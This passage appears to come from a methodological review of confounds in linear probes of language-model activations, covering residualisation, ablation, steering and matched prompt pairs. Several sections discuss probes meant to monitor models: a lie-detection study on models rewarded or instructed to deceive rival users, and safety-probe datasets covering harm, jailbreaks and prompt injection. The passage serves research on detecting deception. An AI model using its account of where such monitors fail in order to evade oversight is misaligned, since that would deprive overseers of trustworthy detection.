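Suppose the researcher finds some reviews for the empty cells, so that 900 of the 1,000 guest-house reviews are favourable, and 100 of the 1,000 airport-hotel reviews. Subtracting each website's average activation now removes b completely, but only part of a. Apart from noise, the residuals are:

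| | Guest houses | Airport hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.1a (900 reviews) | 0.9a (100 reviews) |
| Unfavourable | −0.9a (100 reviews) | −0.1a (900 reviews) |

The average is 0.18a for favourable reviews and −0.18a for unfavourable ones, so a difference of 0.36a remains. In a balanced dataset like this one, the general formula is

remaining difference = (1 − ρ²) × a

where ρ is the correlation between opinion and website, here 0.8. If 99% of the reviews followed the pattern, ρ would be 0.98 and only 4% of the difference would remain. With complete overlap, nothing remains.

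A fall in accuracy after residualisation is ambiguous, because the procedure removes part of the concept along with the confound. If accuracy stays well above chance, the removed features do not fully account for the probe's success. The researcher can also regress the training activations on opinion and website together and subtract only the website's part, which leaves the opinion's part intact. This is impossible when opinion and website overlap completely, because a regression with two identical predictors has no unique solution.

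*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used residualisation in a case where it could be informative. It tested a probe for specious methodology in OLMo 3.1 32B. Prompt length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.81 overall, but 0.49 in one subject area and 0.94 in another. The researchers used a regression to find the direction associated with length and removed it from the activations. The probe's average AUROC on other subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Since length did not determine the label, the score could have fallen to chance, so the result shows that the probe did not depend on a linear effect of length alone. It doesn't show that the rest of the score came from the concept, because other confounds may remain, as may any nonlinear effect of length.

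#### Where to fit the regression

The researcher should fit the regression on the training data alone and apply it unchanged to the test data. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans while controlling for brain size, which correlates with gender at roughly 0.63. When they fitted the regression on the whole dataset, accuracy could fall significantly below chance.

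The reason is easiest to see when the confound equals the label, because the residuals of all favourable reviews then add up to zero. If there are ten such reviews and the eight in the training set have an average residual of 0.1, the two in the test set must average −0.4. The probe learns to associate favourable reviews with positive residuals, but their residuals in the test set are negative on average.

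When Snoek and colleagues refitted the regression on the training part of each cross-validation fold, this bias disappeared. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, which also predicted sex from brain scans, found that refitting gave estimates closer to performance on new data.

Snoek and colleagues also tried dropping participants until brain size and gender were no longer correlated. This made accuracy too high, because the procedure tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. Dropping examples can't remove a complete overlap, since opinion and website still coincide in any subset of the original 2,000 hotel reviews.

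#### Enough exceptions

When the overlap is nearly complete, everything depends on the few exceptions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a rule for the minimum size of a dataset. If two labels agree in a share p of the cases, with p above one half, and the researcher needs at least m cases in which they differ, the dataset must contain at least

N = m / (1 − p)

cases. For m = 25, that means 100 cases at 75% agreement, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. At 100%, no number is enough. This is only a first check, because 25 exceptions may all fall into the same cell or be too few for a precise estimate.

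The correction is also uncertain. Braun estimated how much surface differences contributed to a probe's depth profile and subtracted the estimate. Across random splits of the data, this estimate varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled-label results used in the significance test. Including this variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun's simulations did not reveal the problem because they corrected for the exact surface feature that caused the differences, while in real text the feature used was only an approximation.

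### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* also studied complete overlap in a game where the researcher can break it at will. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
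| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The model answers with one of two letters, and each prompt separately sets which letter stands for which value of the bit, so the letter alone does not reveal that value.

A researcher who wants to detect lies might train a truth probe on ally prompts, where the model is honest, and apply it to rival prompts. On ally prompts, the secret bit always equals the prescribed answer (the study calls this perfect aliasing), so a probe trained on them may track either one. On rival prompts the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

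The table shows how well probes at the final layer ranked rival prompts by the secret bit:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
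| Llama 3.1 8B, gives all rivals the same value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, gives all rivals the same value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe ranked the prompts almost perfectly in reverse, as one would expect if it tracked the prescribed answer. It need not mean that Gemma had learned to hide the truth, since a model that had lost the information would give a score near 0.5. In the last two rows, probes trained the same way mostly ranked the prompts correctly, so the overlap in training does not determine which label a probe will follow.

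Accuracy on held-out ally prompts can't settle this either. Two probes, one trained on one version of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B and the other on a different version, were both 100% accurate on held-out ally prompts from the first version. On the same rival prompts, their AUROCs for the secret bit were 0.080 and 0.986.

Training on both kinds of prompt rules out a probe that follows only the prescribed answer, just as Devbunova's crossed design ruled out one that follows only the format. The mixed training set was also about twice as large, so breaking the overlap may not account for all of the improvement to 1.000. Training a monitor this way would require labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

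The new probe might also be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, where the bit was readable by layer 4. In a second version of the game, the model had to infer the bit. For example, a prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer. In an instructed Gemma 2 9B, the mixed probe's accuracy was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is hard to explain by copying. But this model deceived rivals only about half the time, so the experiment did not reproduce the conditions of the main result.

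The second version can also easily introduce a new overlap. When every training prompt used the "more" rule rather than the "fewer" rule, the bit always matched which queue was larger. At layers 16 and 20, a probe trained on these prompts scored 1.000 on new prompts with the same rule and 0.000 on prompts with the opposite rule. Its score on the opposite rule reached 0.939 only at layer 28.

### Steering and ablation

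Interventions are meant to show whether a model uses what a probe detects. Steering adds a direction to the activations, and ablation removes one. Both normally rely on a direction estimated from the same prompts as the probe, so they have the same confound.

#### Steering against random directions

Sahoo and colleagues subtracted the average activation of one reasoning type from that of another and added the resulting direction at layer 32 while the model retried questions it had previously got wrong. It now answered 40.0% correctly. With 20 random directions of the same length, the average was 31.7%. If five of the 20 did at least as well as the chosen direction, then

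p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

and the paper concludes that the geometry has no functional link to the reasoning mode.

The test was too small to support that conclusion. It used at most 15 questions, so one more correct answer changes the score by at least 6.7 points. With only 20 random directions, the chosen one would have had to beat all of them to reach significance. The main outcome was also indirect, because switching to another type of reasoning need not correct a wrong answer. However, the researchers report that chosen and random directions also produced similar shifts in reasoning type. In a further test, adding two directions at once made the output incoherent every time, even with random pairs, so the push was too strong to show what a particular direction does.

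A significant result would also have been ambiguous. For example, the direction from the average LogiQA prompt to the average ARC prompt includes any differences in topic and vocabulary between the two datasets.

A larger null result would still not show that the concept is absent. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the mixed probe ranked the secret bit perfectly in the Gemma model trained to deceive. Adding its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. In the instructed Gemma model, the direction from ally prompts changed answers much more than the mixed direction did, although it was worse at detecting the bit. When the bit was 1, varying the strength and sign of the ally direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, compared with between 37% and 52% for the mixed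 direction.

#### Removing one direction

To remove a direction w of length 1, the researcher replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · w) w

and observes whether the model's performance falls. If it doesn't, the model may still need the information, because, as Barez and colleagues cautioned, it may hold a second copy. *Refit the Probe* gives a small example. Suppose an activation has two entries that both equal the label y, so h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a newly trained one can read y from the second entry, and so can the model.

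The study tested this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd. After a probe's direction was removed from the activations, a new probe trained on the altered activations had practically the same accuracy. In one case, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

It then repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction, until new probes performed at chance or it had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. On the odd-or-even task and one about rearranging three objects, removing a single direction had lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions found this way lowered it by 78 to 98% of the distance to chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type. Removing random sets of the same size lowered it by less than 4%. The single-direction test had made the information look unimportant,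 even though most of the networks' performance depended on it.

The results were less clear on a task about nested brackets, where the procedure always reached its limit of 100 dimensions and removing 100 random dimensions also did a lot of damage. Pretrained models with 768 dimensions also lost most of their accuracy on the odd-or-even task, but new probes could usually still recover some of the information after 256 removals.

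*LEACE* explains why the choice of direction matters. With two classes, removing the direction of the difference between the class means is enough to defeat every linear classifier. In the example with h = (y, y), that direction is (1, 1), and removing it leaves (0, 0). A trained probe's weights usually point elsewhere, so removing their direction leaves some difference between the means.

When a concept and its source overlap completely, even fully erasing the concept from the activations can't separate their effects. Erasing the differences between the average activations for LogiQA, ARC and αNLI would remove the reasoning type along with the three benchmarks' topics and vocabulary. If Qwen3-14B then answered fewer questions correctly, the experiment would not show which of these losses caused the drop.

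## Building prompt sets matched in their words

When a concept and its source overlap completely, the researcher needs different prompts. One option is to build a lexically matched dataset, in which counting words does not help to predict the label. Four sentences about a hotel dinner show how this can work:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Beer | The beer was cold. | The beer was warm. |
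| Soup | The soup was warm. | The soup was cold. |

Each word occurs equally often in both columns, so a classifier can't learn the labels from word counts. "Cold" is good in a beer but bad in a soup, so the classifier has to combine the adjective with the noun to label the sentences correctly.

### The steps

A researcher can build such a set in six steps:

1. Write a frame, which is the text that both members of a pair share ("The beer was …"). The layout, the instructions and anything else around the prompt are part of it.
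2. Change only the span that decides the label. This gives a minimal pair, two examples that share all their text except that span.
3. Use each span on both sides across the dataset. "Cold" has to be favourable as often as it is unfavourable.
4. Balance length and source. Neither label should have longer prompts on average, and each source should supply both labels equally often.
5. Keep the two members of a pair, and everything made from them, on the same side of the split between training and test data.
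6. Train a word-count classifier on the finished set, using the same split. If it beats chance, find the words with the largest weights, rewrite some pairs to balance them, and test again.

Minimal pairs alone do not fully match two prompt sets in their words. If the prompts in each pair have equal length, the words they share have the same frequency in both sets, so those words cannot help a probe that counts words. But if every pair replaces "lovely" with "awful", those two words still separate the sets perfectly. Using each swapped word or phrase equally often in both sets removes that difference too.

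### Minimal pairs, crossed designs and word combinations

Minimal pairs control for everything in the frame, including features the researcher never thought of. A crossed design, such as Devbunova's combination of purpose and format, controls only for the features the researcher chose to cross, but it can use natural text. When the label depends on a combination of words, as in Leung's negated sentences, no single word can explain the probe's accuracy.

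| Design | What it rules out | What can still reveal the label |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Topic, source, layout and other shared features | The words in the changed span |
| Crossed design | The features that the researcher crossed | Traces of the source or rewriting behind each group |
| Label from a word combination | Any single word | Set phrases, and combinations that the model computes for other reasons |

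The designs also work together, and the sentences about beer and soup are an example of all three.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used matched prompts early on to look for a representation of truth in LLaMA-2 models. One of their sets uses the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false statement per city. Many of the world's large cities are in China, so if every country were equally likely to be picked for the false statements, most statements ending in "China" would be true. Marks and Tegmark therefore picked each country for the false statements as often as it appeared in the true ones.

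That makes the balance close but not exact, because a Chinese city cannot have "China" as its false country. If 30 of 100 cities were in China, about 21 of the other 70 would be falsely paired with it, and a statement ending in "China" would be true in 30 of about 51 cases. Shuffling the list of true countries among the cities, so that no city keeps its own, gives an exact balance as long as no country has more than half of the cities.

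Another set contains statements such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and pairs 45 different numbers in every possible order. Each statement has a counterpart with the same words and the opposite label, so a word-count classifier gives both the same score. A probe that takes word order into account could still be right 76% of the time by using only the first number and classifying the statement as true if that number is in the upper half of the range. The companion set uses "smaller than", where this rule is wrong 76% of the time, so the first number alone doesn't predict the label when the two sets are combined.

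Marks and Tegmark used negation for a similar purpose. A probe for truth might only detect how likely the text is, because true statements often pair words that occur together, such as "Paris" and "France". In their statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, but −0.63 when the same statements were negated with "not". A feature such as close association between words therefore predicts "true" in one set and "false" in the other, so its contributions largely cancel in a probe trained on both.

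Training probes on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. For the cities, most of the gain was on other negated statements, perhaps only because the training data now included the word "not". The gain from adding "smaller than" is better evidence, because it extended to datasets with a very different structure. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text also did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were improbable, so likelihood cannot explain the truth probes' results there.

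Some combinations of words test a probe less strictly than others. Marks and Tegmark also joined two statements with "and", making each true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that half of the joint statements were true. A probe that used only the first statement would be right whenever that statement was false (29% of cases) and in 71% of the cases where it was true, or 79% of the time overall. In the beer and soup example, a probe that used only the noun or only the adjective would be right 50% of the time.

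### Twenty-six public datasets and six new ones

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used minimal pairs on a much larger scale. They wanted to use model size and the number of training labels to predict the accuracy of a safety probe, which monitors a model for harmful requests or behaviour. They therefore needed datasets that a probe could not learn to classify perfectly after a few examples.

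One study examined 26 public safety datasets, including BeaverTails, ToxicChat and OR-Bench. On 14 of them, it could score a word-count classifier while keeping related examples, such as those from one conversation or template, together. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00. On seven of the 14, a probe on the model Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 or more with only 32 labelled examples.

The datasets near 1.00 can hardly distinguish a probe for harm from a probe for vocabulary.

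Wu and Wei then built six datasets of their own, with up to a million training labels and 36,000 test examples each. The last two columns show how many labels a probe needed for an AUROC of 0.90 on two sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Dataset | Shared by both members of a pair | What decides the label | Labels needed, 7B | Labels needed, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Subject and relation | The object, such as "United States Army" | Over 1,000,000 | 2,900 |
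| Sycophancy | The user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | Whether the assistant agrees with something false | 3,000 | 780 |
| Policy violation | A message or exchange to moderate | The policy clause shown with it | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| General harm | Much of a request's wording | The remaining words | 920 | 120 |
| Jailbreak | Text meant to make a model comply | The request inside it | Over 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
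| Prompt injection | An email, web page or other document | The request hidden in it | 8,200 | 1,300 |

These figures are for CC++, a linear probe on the activations of all layers. It gives every token a score, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. The same kind of probe needed only 32 labels on half of the public sets.

The truth statements come from Wikidata5M, a collection of facts about people, places and things. Wu and Wei wrote one template for each of 37 relations, such as birthplace or political party. The false answer is always the true answer for another subject in the same relation. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" is false, but the same ending is true of somebody else. Answers therefore appear in both true and false statements, though not necessarily equally often.

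In the jailbreak and prompt-injection sets, both prompts in a pair have identical surrounding text, so a classifier cannot use it to predict the label. About one in five jailbreak examples also encodes the request, for instance by replacing letters with digits, so that a word-count classifier cannot detect the words that determine the label.

Matching can also change what the label means. Every example in the jailbreak set contains a jailbreak or an encoding, and every example in the injection set contains an injection. The probe has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so a high score doesn't show that it can detect jailbreaks or injections. In the sycophancy set the assistant always agrees, and a probe that detects only false claims could separate the two classes in nine of the ten phrasings. In the tenth, the user doubts an answer, so the assistant is wrong to agree when that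 answer is true.

### Keeping count of one-sided words

The general-harm set was the hardest to match, because no table of facts could supply the pairs. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote them from harmful requests in 31 public sources. It rephrased each request as a person might type it, then wrote a harmless version that kept as many of the words as possible. One request asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money".

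A writer who does this half a million times develops habits. To counter them, Wu and Wei kept a running ledger of one-sided words. Every 60 seconds, a program went through the finished pairs and calculated for each word, apart from common function words,

D = (pairs with the word only on the harmful side) − (pairs with the word only on the harmless side)

When D reached 30 in either direction, the program listed the word so that later prompt pairs would use it on the other side. Wu and Wei later did the same for pairs of words, with a limit of 20. Using a word in both prompts of a pair also neutralises it. For example, one pair contains a request for ways to "hold a worker to a debt that she can never pay off" and a request for ways to help her out of a debt that she can never pay off.

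The ledger did not prevent large imbalances. After the writing was finished, Wu and Wei had about half of the one-sided pairs edited for the six worst groups of words. The table gives the results for two of them, out of 522,671 pairs:

| Word | More common in | Net one-sided pairs before editing | After editing | Accuracy from this word alone, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | Harmful requests | 13,896 | 7,377 | 51.3% | 50.7% |
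| own | Harmless requests | 14,815 | 5,988 | 51.4% | 50.6% |

The accuracies follow from a simple rule: label a request harmful if it contains "never" and harmless otherwise. With P pairs, this rule is right in a share of

1/2 + D/(2P)

of the requests, because pairs with the word on both sides cancel out. For "own", the rule is the reverse. Neither word is worth much alone, but a classifier with a million examples can learn thousands of such small imbalances. A ledger is useful during the writing, and only a classifier trained on the finished set can show what the remaining imbalances add up to.

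Wu and Wei did run a word-count baseline, but they give the results for their own datasets only in a chart, so readers cannot subtract an exact word-count score from the probe's, as they can for Choo and colleagues' requests. They report that the median pair differs by seven words and that only 15% of pairs differ by three or fewer, so many pairs differ by more words than the one about banknotes.

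### What the probes achieved after matching

On the truth set, with a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for the one with 72 billion. In terms of AUROC, this is a rise from 0.82 to 0.944. Across the seven model sizes, the error approximately followed

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, so each doubling of the model's size reduced it by about 14%.

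This result suggests that the probes were detecting something the models had computed. The text was the same for every model, so a word-count classifier would have had the same score throughout. Larger models do have longer activation vectors, which give the probe more to work with, but replacing a last-token linear probe with a small neural network, which has more capacity, left the AUROC practically unchanged on average across 13 models.

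Second, Wu and Wei kept each relation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The test statements include some about who is married to whom and the original language of films. A probe could not have learned the usual answers to these from training examples of the same relation.

Third, a last-token probe on the first layer was close to chance, with an error of 0.40 to 0.48 after 100,000 labels. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. A mean-pooled probe at layer 0 would test the words in Wu and Wei's statements more directly.

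It is less clear that the probes detected truth. All 37 templates are affirmative, so true statements will usually also be the more likely ones. Marks and Tegmark used negation to address this problem. Some false statements are implausible even to a reader who does not know the fact. In one pair from the sycophancy set, the name alone suggests that A. Boovaraghamoorthy belongs to an Indian party, the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam, rather than to the National Socialist German Workers' Party.

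Wu and Wei may have made such cues more common by how they selected facts for the sycophancy set. To make sure that the models had learned the facts, they kept only pairs that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, got right. But a small model can also get a pair right because a name sounds Indian, and the filter removes pairs where such a cue leads to the wrong answer.

Spelling can also reveal the answer. Wu and Wei removed facts whose subject and answer share a word, but "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" remained. A classifier given one statement at a time had an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on another test relation, "is a subclass of". Wu and Wei left both relations in the test set. Counting single words would not reveal this cue, because the cue is the resemblance between the changed span and the frame.

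For the general-harm result, a label check flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the supposedly harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, and Wu and Wei kept them all. If these requests are really harmless, even a perfect detector of harm would rank them no higher than the harmless twins and get half of the comparisons involving them wrong, for an error of about 0.026. But Wu and Wei's fitted curve puts the probe's error at about 0.01 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

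The most likely explanation is that most flagged requests are mild but still worse than the harmless ones, so the probe correctly ranks them higher. The probe may instead have learned how Claude writes each side. Relabelling the flagged pairs by hand would help decide between these explanations.

### Testing whether similar sentences explain transfer

Even with minimal pairs, a probe may transfer from one dataset to another because the datasets contain similar sentences. Li and Kim (2026) tested this explanation in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. They used 40 datasets of pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", with each dataset covering one grammatical rule. For 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, they trained a difference-of-means probe on each dataset and tested it on all 40.

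For each pair of datasets, Li and Kim measured how much the distributions of sentence length differed, what share of words the datasets had in common, and how similar their average activations were. Probes transferred better between similar datasets, but when Li and Kim used a regression to subtract the effect of all three measures, average accuracy remained well above that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

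So general similarity probably doesn't explain most of the transfer. But the measures compare each dataset as a whole, using only its grammatical sentences. They could miss a cue that distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in both datasets, such as a particular word ending.

Li and Kim also ran a control within the sentences by training probes on the token just before the point where a sentence becomes ungrammatical. The two sentences may already differ in wording there, but neither contains an error yet. These probes' accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the accuracy of the shuffled-label probes. One token later, probes succeeded in all 25 models.

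A third check reversed the usual relationship between grammar and probability. The training set combined grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% with ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%. A probe that detected probability would have learned the wrong direction and fallen below chance on ordinary sentences, but the largest loss of accuracy in any model was 3.19 points. Researchers who cannot write new prompts can use this method if their collection contains enough exceptions to the usual pattern.

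### How matching can fail

#### Splitting up the pairs

Matched pairs need more care than ordinary data when they are split into training and test sets, because the two members are nearly identical but have opposite labels. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a probe trained to tell whether a passage contradicted information stored in the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training data were 852 activations from pairs of passages, one with the original answer and one with a different answer in its place.

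When Yen split the activations at random, the probe's test accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Most test passages had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label, and the probe tended to predict that label. Accuracy was 0.56 when Yen kept both passages of each pair on the same side of the split.

If 80% of the examples are in the training set, about 80% of test examples have their partner there. A probe that copied the partner's label, and guessed when the partner wasn't in the training set, would be right in only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases. Accuracy below chance is a reason to check the split before looking for an unusual representation.

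Splitting prompts at random can also make a probe look better than it is. Wu and Wei placed each harmful request in several jailbreak texts, always with the same label. With versions of the same request in both the training and test sets, a probe could score well by recognising the request, so all versions have to go in the same set. Wu and Wei also checked the injection pairs for duplicates and removed one training pair because it shared a request with the held-out data.

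*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) applied the same rule to words. The paper studied when a model learns facts like "The keys to the cabinet" needing a plural verb. Nearly all its experiments kept prompts with the same noun, pair of names or pair of numbers in one fold. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the activations told plural subjects from singular ones with close to 100% accuracy early in training, while a probe on only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance. Part of this gap may come from the split itself, because similar embeddings may let the activation probe recognise plural nouns that were not in its training data.

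With a small matched set, a probe can score high by chance even when the split is correct. Yen also compared 108 statements in which the model had restored a true year with 62 in which it had copied a false one, all produced under the same instruction. At the last layer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, but 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91, so an AUROC of 0.85 would have meant very little. After correction for the number of layers, only the last layer's score stood out from those of random directions, and only with two of three methods of drawing them. Scoring a thousand random directions on the same activations takes little computation and shows how high a probe has to score to stand out from chance.

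#### Odd sentences and the habits of the writer

Keeping most of a sentence while reversing its meaning often produces text that nobody would write. "Passable stage money notes" is one example, and another of Wu and Wei's pairs turns "Their account numbers, please" into "Their auction numbers, please". This matters most if one side is odder than the other, because a probe could then do well by detecting awkward text. The harmless side may well be less natural, since Claude could phrase the harmful requests freely but had to reuse their words in the harmless twins.

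One way to check is to compute the probability the model gives each prompt and see how well that probability alone predicts the label. If it predicts the label better than chance, the researcher can rewrite the awkward prompts or select pairs with similar probabilities.

A language model that writes the prompts also introduces patterns in their wording. Claude wrote both sides, which helps because a probe could separate the sides by style if only one were rewritten text. But the instructions for the two sides differed, which led to different vocabulary. "Own" probably became a marker of harmless prompts because the simplest way to make a request about theft acceptable is to let people take what belongs to them. In one pair, a shopper at a self-checkout scans one item and bags five, and in the harmless version the five are "bags of your own".

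Pairs written by people or by a different model are a better test of whether a probe depends on such habits. Wu and Wei's jailbreak and injection sets can't be used for this because they reuse the general-harm requests or rewrites of them.

#### Missing words

Wu and Wei rejected any pair whose harmful request contained "hack", "steal", "illegal", "scam" or one of several similar words. They also rejected harmless requests with phrases such as "quietly" or "without getting caught". These rules remove the most obvious cues, but banning a word on only one side can create a new cue. If only harmless requests may contain "hack", any request with that word must be harmless. The ledger can list "hack" as a word to use in harmful requests, but the ban then rejects every pair whose harmful request uses it, so a ban should apply to both sides.

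Banning a word from both sides of the matched pairs still causes a problem when the word is part of the concept, as insults are for toxicity. A probe trained only on such pairs has no training examples in which the user openly states a harmful purpose, and testing it on such pairs doesn't measure whether it would detect those requests. Researchers who want to use the probe as a monitor should therefore also test it on ordinary harmful requests and report that score separately from the matched-pair score.
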